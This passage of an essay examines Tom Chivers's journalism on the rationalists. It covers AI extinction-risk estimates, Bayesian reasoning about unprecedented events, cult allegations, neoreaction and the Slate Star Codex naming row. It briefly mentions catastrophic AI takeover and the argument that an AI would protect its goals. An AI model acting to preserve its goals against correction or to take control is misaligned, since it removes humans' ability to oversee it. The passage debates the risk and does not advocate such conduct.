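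More recent estimates are mostly higher, but they come from people who have chosen to work on the problem. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people in the field of existential risk was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, after millions of people discovered that leading researchers discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more. In the same week Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) covered the story as a news item in Flagship and doesn't give Chivers's opinion.

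The reasons people disagree about the risk are more useful than their estimates of it. UnHerd attributes part of the gap between Yudkowsky's estimate and Alexander's, which was below 25% by 2025, to how fast they think an AI could go from harmless to dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks it might take hours, which would leave no time to notice a mistake and fix it. The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects Yudkowsky's comparison between training an AI and human evolution. He thinks training is more like the way a person learns, so strange and dangerous values are unlikely to appear by accident. He and a colleague, Nora Belrose, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

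The same article calls a 25% chance "at least three orders of magnitude too high for me". This implies a maximum acceptable risk of about 1 in 4,000. Even the optimists' 1% is 40 times that. People who disagree widely about the odds can therefore agree that the odds are too high, which is roughly the position Chivers took in 2019.

### Bayes' theorem and an event without precedent

In *Everything Is Predictable*, Chivers starts with Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman, and then relates Bayes' theorem to medical tests, superforecasters, theories of the brain and the failure of many published studies to replicate.

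Bayes' theorem starts with a prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. They then estimate how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiply the prior odds by that ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose somebody gives a 1% chance to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. Out of 10,000 possible worlds, the claim is true in 100 and false in 9,900. If the evidence turns up in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, it appears in 40 worlds where the claim is true and 990 where it is false. The new probability is 40 out of 1,030, or about 3.9%. The evidence was quite strong, but the claim is still very probably false. For the same reason, a positive test for a rare disease often means less than patients expect.

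The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Prior | After the same evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 31% |

On most questions, the starting probability matters less over time because evidence keeps arriving. After ten independent pieces of evidence of this strength, the person who started at 0.1% would be at 99.9% and would almost agree with the person who started at 10%. Superforecasters benefit in a similar way, because they regularly get scores that help them learn from their mistakes. Tetlock identified them in tournaments with hundreds of questions, most of which had an answer within about a year. He scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and what happened, with lower scores being better, so a forecast of 80% for something that happened scored 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scored 0.49.

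Forecasters get no such feedback on extinction. If humanity is still here in 2100, forecasts of 0.38% and 3.9% will both score almost perfectly, and if it isn't, nobody will be left to score them. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same problem. A contract's price normally works as a rough probability, but nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, so its price would be a poor guide to the risk.

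There is no agreed way to choose a prior for something that has never happened. A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows the difficulty. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule gives a chance of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen at least once in the next *m* years. Homo sapiens has survived for about 300,000 years, which makes the chance of extinction by 2100 about 0.025%. But people have been doing AI research for only about 70 years, and counting from then gives 51%. Neither figure deserves much trust, and people can only look back on a past in which humans survived. Yet the figures differ by a factor of about 2,000, and one has to choose between them before considering any evidence about how AI systems behave.

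The book describes a theory called predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects the prediction when it is wrong. The size of the correction depends on how much it trusts the prediction and how much it trusts the senses. In a well-known demonstration, most people who look at the hollow back of a mask see an ordinary face that sticks out, even when they know it is hollow, because a lifetime of seeing faces outweighs what is in front of them. This is sensible almost all the time, since nearly every face does stick out. Similarly, somebody who reads the argument about AI and still can't feel that it is true may be relying on an equally strong expectation that the world will not end. They can't use Bayes' theorem to determine whether AI is one of the rare cases where that expectation is wrong.

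## How he reports on the rationalists, and whether he is too sympathetic

In the 2021 interview, Chivers said his two aims as a journalist are to find things that are true and to persuade people who don't already agree. To find what is true, he sets one line of evidence against another. He was rather flattered when someone told him that he never seems to reach a conclusion. To persuade readers, he tries to show them that a view they dislike is "not wrong or evil". His example was an article arguing that unconscious bias training doesn't work. He said it was tricky to write because racism is still a problem even if the training does nothing about it.

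This approach relies on what Chivers calls decoupling, which means considering a claim apart from its history and associations. He took the idea from the blogger John Nerst and discussed it in Clearer Thinking's *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), a podcast interview. "Wamb" is Nerst's word for the opposite of a nerd, someone who cares more about social harmony than about being correct. Chivers recalled the anger in Britain at a report that tens of thousands of people had died within weeks of officials declaring them fit for work. He found that the count included deaths in the weeks before each decision, and that many of the people counted had lost their benefits because they had already died. When he pointed this out, people told him he was quibbling, since even one death was too many.

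He also sees the other side's case. His young children sometimes announce that a stranger is enormously fat, and he would like them to care a little less about the truth. But the rationalists decouple more readily than almost anyone, and a reporter who shares the habit will find them easy to understand and may be slow to see what bothers other people.

### Who helped him and who kept their distance

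According to Aaronson's *Book review*, Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions from Chivers, over Skype. Chivers did not hold this wariness against him or against Alexander, who shared it. Chivers theorized that many rationalists lack a social filter, so they say what seems true to them, get a furious reaction, and come to see journalists as an extension of that reaction.

The people he admired most were Paul Crowley, his guide at meetings, and Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. He said that when he disagrees with either of them, his first reaction is that he is probably wrong. That is modest, and they may deserve such deference, but it is an odd way for a reporter to treat his sources.

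The long-standing rationalist who reviewed the book thought Chivers had been surprisingly careful to write only about things he understood. *Book review* corrects him mostly on details. Chivers called the rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians", people who think the right act is whichever produces the most well-being. The reviewer replied that the leading rationalists do judge acts by their consequences, but mostly avoid committing to so specific a theory. The reviewer ends by wishing Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together, and calls this one "a close substitute". The reviewer meant this as praise, but a critic could quote it as evidence that Chivers had got too close to the rationalists.

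### Whether they are a cult

Poole (2019) was less enthusiastic about the book in his Spectator review, *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* He found it "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled", and preferred a new book on AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which he thought better reasoned and more orderly. He asked whether the rationalists were just another movement expecting the end of the world or, as one sceptic put it, a "sex cult". Even if they were, he thought, people might need to take them seriously, as they should the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth.

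Poole separated the character of the group from the truth of its argument, and Chivers does the same at book length. Aaronson thought this made the book so valuable because, as far as he knew, almost no other outsider had judged the rationalists' ideas on a scale from true to false instead of from quirky to offensive. He also reported that Chivers kept challenging the people he met with points that would have refuted their worldview if correct, and that they enjoyed this, which one wouldn't expect of a cult.

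The separation works well for an argument that readers can check, such as why an AI would protect its goals. It works less well for a probability of extinction, which most readers have to take on trust. If members of a group tend to defer to its leaders, similar estimates from ten of them are much weaker evidence than similar estimates from ten strangers. So whether the rationalists are a cult has some bearing on how far to believe their estimates.

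Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, has since written *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, based on interviews with ten people connected with troubled groups on the edges of the community. Brennan considers the community as a whole remarkably functional, but counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. At Leverage Research, which was trying to build a complete theory of psychology, staff began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from one person to another. Many came to take the occult literally, and factions fought each other through rituals. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have been linked to six violent deaths.

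All those deaths came after Chivers's book, so he could not have reported them. Leverage was active while he was doing his research, but he went to a few meetings with a kind guide and was unlikely to find out what happened in closed groups. Brennan knew the interviewees well, and some were former partners.

Brennan's explanation of the events is a bigger problem for Chivers than the events themselves. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause, whereas academics often treat a cult's beliefs as secondary to isolation and manipulation by a leader. Brennan thinks the Zizians turned violent because they sincerely accepted an obscure version of decision theory under which you should always escalate when threatened. Rationalists consider it a virtue to "take ideas seriously", which means working out everything that follows from a belief and acting on it.

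In his UnHerd essay on AI, Chivers admired this habit. He accepted on Clearer Thinking that people who have it would often be wrong, but the harm he had in mind was that some clever people might work on a problem that turned out not to exist, whereas in Brennan's cases people got hurt. Brennan does not want rationalists to give up the habit, which also led them to worry early about Covid and AI. The groups that stayed healthy were mostly doing something that could visibly fail, such as learning to program. Those that went wrong spent up to ten hours at a time discussing one another's psychology.

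### Neoreaction and the row over Comment 171

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic online movement whose members, according to Chivers, want to replace democracies with hereditary monarchies. In Aaronson's summary of the book, they became associated with the rationalists after misogynists and white nationalists found that people on rationalist forums would debate them politely, when most other sites would have banned them. Many of them gathered there, and the forums' reputation suffered. The rationalists could not easily fix this, because hearing out people they disagree with is central to what they do.

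The book then turns to a row that began on Aaronson's blog at the end of 2014. In a discussion of feminism and sexual harassment, Aaronson wrote a comment, later known as Comment 171, about how terrified of women he had been as a young man. He had been so afraid of seeming like a predator that he had constant suicidal thoughts and begged a psychiatrist for drugs to castrate him chemically. He did not recognise himself in articles about the "male privilege" of nerds, and said he was only 97% on board with feminism. Some feminist bloggers attacked him, and one called the comment "a yalp of entitlement". Alexander answered with a furious 10,000-word essay. He argued that privilege does not run along a single scale, so society can make both women in science and shy male nerds miserable, in different ways.

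Chivers openly sided with Aaronson. He found Aaronson's comment "thoughtful and rather sweet", and wrote that the bloggers had "weirdly" picked it up. The reply he quotes was cruel, so his reaction is understandable. But it was also easy to reject, and a woman who had left a technical job because of harassment might have given a better one.

### The dispute over Alexander's surname

Chivers took part in the Slate Star Codex affair as well as writing about it. In early summer 2020, Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, was researching an article about Alexander's blog, and many rationalists feared it would be an attack. Chivers spoke to Metz on the record, encouraged others to do so, and reassured Alexander that Metz was acting in good faith. Aaronson, in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, says he gave similar reassurances because he knew and trusted Metz's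 reporting on quantum computing.

Metz then said his editors would not run the article without Alexander's surname. In June, Alexander deleted the blog and left a single post explaining why. He thought patients should know very little about their psychiatrist's life outside work. He had also received death threats, and somebody had rung his clinic, pretending to be a patient, to try to get him fired.

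Chivers called the deletion a disaster in an UnHerd article that week and said he was "a huge fan" of the blog. He also disclosed that he had once benefited from Alexander's trust. About two years earlier, a rationalist had predicted that Chivers's book would be a hatchet job and offered to bet on it. Alexander took the bet, with $1,000 going to the winner's choice of charity, and won.

Chivers mainly argued that naming Alexander served no purpose. He expected the article to be broadly positive, and thought it "just crazy" to praise a blogger while showing his enemies where to find him. If the newspaper had thought Alexander was a dangerous racist, it would at least have had a reason to expose him. Chivers also pointed out that the Times lets other people stay anonymous when they have reason to fear for their safety.

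In March 2024 Metz gave his side to ZMD, a rationalist blogger. *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* records him saying that Alexander was too influential to ignore and that a newspaper should leave out facts only for a very good reason, such as protecting a source in a war zone. He had found Alexander's surname in less than five minutes. Chivers had found it too, from clues on the blog, and admitted that this was "a mildly creepy thing to do".

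But Alexander was mainly worried that his patients would find the blog. A reader of the blog could find his real name fairly easily, but a patient who searched for that name was less likely to find the blog, and an article in the Times would change that permanently. One of ZMD's readers argued that patients might have a legitimate interest in what their psychiatrist writes. That is a better argument for printing the name than the five minutes, though it would apply to any doctor with a pseudonym.

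Alexander left his job, started a new blog in January 2021 and published his surname himself. He conceded that anonymity had made him feel safe and comfortable but probably hadn't been necessary to keep him alive. He also concluded that the article had not started out as a hit piece, so Chivers seems to have judged Metz's original intentions correctly.

### The profile and its defenders

The Times published its profile on 13 February 2021. Three days later, Chivers (2021) wrote in UnHerd that it came "perilously close to outright misrepresentation". Metz had written that Alexander "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and had described Murray as proposing a link between race and IQ. Chivers objected that the post never mentions race, and that Alexander and Murray agreed only that poverty has a genetic component.

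Alexander's post is mainly about how hard it is to help poor people. He says he is among those who think that everyone is in it together but that helping is very difficult, and that Murray is the only public figure he can think of who agrees. Both doubt that a 55-year-old lorry driver from Kentucky can learn to code, and would give people a basic income. Metz told ZMD that what he wrote was true, and that Alexander and the community often discussed race and intelligence. If so, Metz could have quoted one of those discussions. Readers of his sentence would wrongly assume that this post was one of them.

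Chivers was less convincing in 2020, when he suggested that people took Alexander for a neoreactionary because they had misread him. Alexander had written a long explanation of neoreactionary views and then a long rebuttal. But Will Wilkinson, a writer with close friends in the community, pointed to a leaked email in which, by his account, Alexander said he found much of value in neoreactionary thinking and criticised it publicly partly to divert suspicion. Alexander had also written that he liked eugenics, though he objected to coercion and meant something closer to parents choosing their children's genes. Neither makes him a white supremacist, but they show that his critics had more evidence than a few unrepresentative comments from his readers.

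Wilkinson thought Metz had been doing his job, since any competent reporter will wonder what someone is hiding if he destroys his own website to stop a fairly ordinary article about him. He thought Alexander feared that his patients would connect him with his posts on race, gender and neoreaction. That is a guess about motive, and it is compatible with the reasons Alexander gave. Wilkinson also complained that the community had treated Metz appallingly. Metz reported in the profile that he had woken to a torrent of abuse, and that the blog's readers had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

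*The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the controversy, argues that the Times was wrong to name Alexander and that the profile misrepresented him, but dismisses talk of a planned hit job as "silly and conspiratorial". In its account, Metz knew the community only superficially and fitted it into a story his paper was already telling, about people who make racial and gender inequality worse. The essay contrasts his profile with an earlier New Yorker article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, which also criticised the rationalists but which most of them accepted as fair.

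Chivers's essay does not mention the abuse of Metz, though he was writing about the article that reported it. In 2020 he had described the harassment of Alexander in detail. The omission is probably the clearest case of his sympathies affecting what he told his readers.

### Persuasion and the "gateway" charge

Most of the 2021 essay is about why people see the rationalists as a gateway to the hard right. Chivers thinks they do because Alexander tries to change his readers' minds, while most opinion writers cheer on their own side. When Alexander defends billionaires' charity, he begins by telling critics that he understands their concern about the power of the very rich. To argue for free speech, he uses the example of a woman whose boss, a supporter of George W. Bush, fired her over a Democratic bumper sticker. If politics is a fight between Team A and Team B, somebody who uses Team A's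 language to make its members doubt themselves looks like a traitor, and people hate traitors more than enemies.

Chivers offered himself as an example. Alexander had persuaded him that discrimination alone can't explain why there are so few women in technology. Women were once shut out of almost all professions, but they now make up half of new law and medical students and only about 20% of engineers. Within medicine, they are the majority of psychiatrists and paediatricians and a minority of surgeons and radiologists. Alexander's explanation is that women are on average more interested in working with people, and men with things. The figures suggest that something differs between fields, but it could be interests, working hours, or how each profession treats the women who join it. Alexander has also moved Chivers to the left, by convincing him that trigger warnings are good.

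Chivers answers the charge itself with a 2019 survey in which liberals and social democrats among the blog's readers outnumbered conservatives by eight to one. The journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested that Metz use the same surveys to check whether the blog led people to extremism. They are useful evidence that most readers weren't on the right. But to find out whether the blog was a gateway, somebody would have to question the same readers repeatedly and see whether their views changed. Chivers had also written that about 1% of users produce most online comments. He used this to argue that nobody should judge the community by its worst comments, but it also means a few extremists can set the tone of a forum where most readers are liberal.

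His theory about traitors may well be right about some of the critics, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong. Chivers allows that radicalisation may be a real problem, then says he doesn't think it is the real reason for the hostility, and doesn't discuss the problem further. He would not accept this from someone who explained why rationalists are drawn to stories about the apocalypse but never addressed the argument about AI.

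### The charge that he is a rationalist himself

Aaronson predicted in 2019 that people would accuse Chivers of being a "closet rationalist", too sympathetic to write about the community with any detachment. He answered that the book reads this way because Chivers treats the rationalists as clever people he might learn from, not as "monkeys in a zoo". Aaronson is not a neutral judge, since Chivers takes his side over Comment 171 in the book, and Aaronson has said that Alexander's defence of him in that row affects his opinion of the blog.

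Chivers has been open about his sympathies. He joked in 2020 that until Alexander's blog came back, about 20% of the links in his UnHerd articles would be broken. But a writer can be close to the rationalists without being gentle with them. Brennan is much closer to them than Chivers is, and wrote a far more damaging account, because Brennan sought out people the community had failed.

The rationalists have become more powerful, which gives critics another reason to want tougher reporting. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) quotes an AI researcher, Sonia Joseph, who considers gatherings such as a summer programme at the rationalists' Berkeley conference centre a more important way into AI safety work than academia. Duncan, a software engineer, wrote *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and warned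 that AI could kill everyone. Duncan thinks nobody can judge such warnings without knowing the subculture that many of them come from. He describes workshops that former participants call coercive, an interest in race science, and the rise of Curtis Yarvin, an anti-democratic blogger whose ideas have reached the US vice president's office.

Some of this was already visible in 2019, and Chivers did write about the neoreactionaries, but Yarvin's influence on the White House came later. Duncan's stronger point is that former members of the community now staff AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that fund them, with friendships and love affairs running through all of these. Chivers's habit of setting people aside and examining the argument is not much help here, because when someone's friends are responsible for checking their work, a reporter needs to look into those relationships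 too.

Chivers's sympathy for the rationalists is still no guide to whether AI is dangerous. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, has none of that sympathy. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published there, he calls the popular versions of their ideas absurd and says it gives him pause that so many of the people predicting disaster come from that world. But he warns against concluding from this that "AI is fine".
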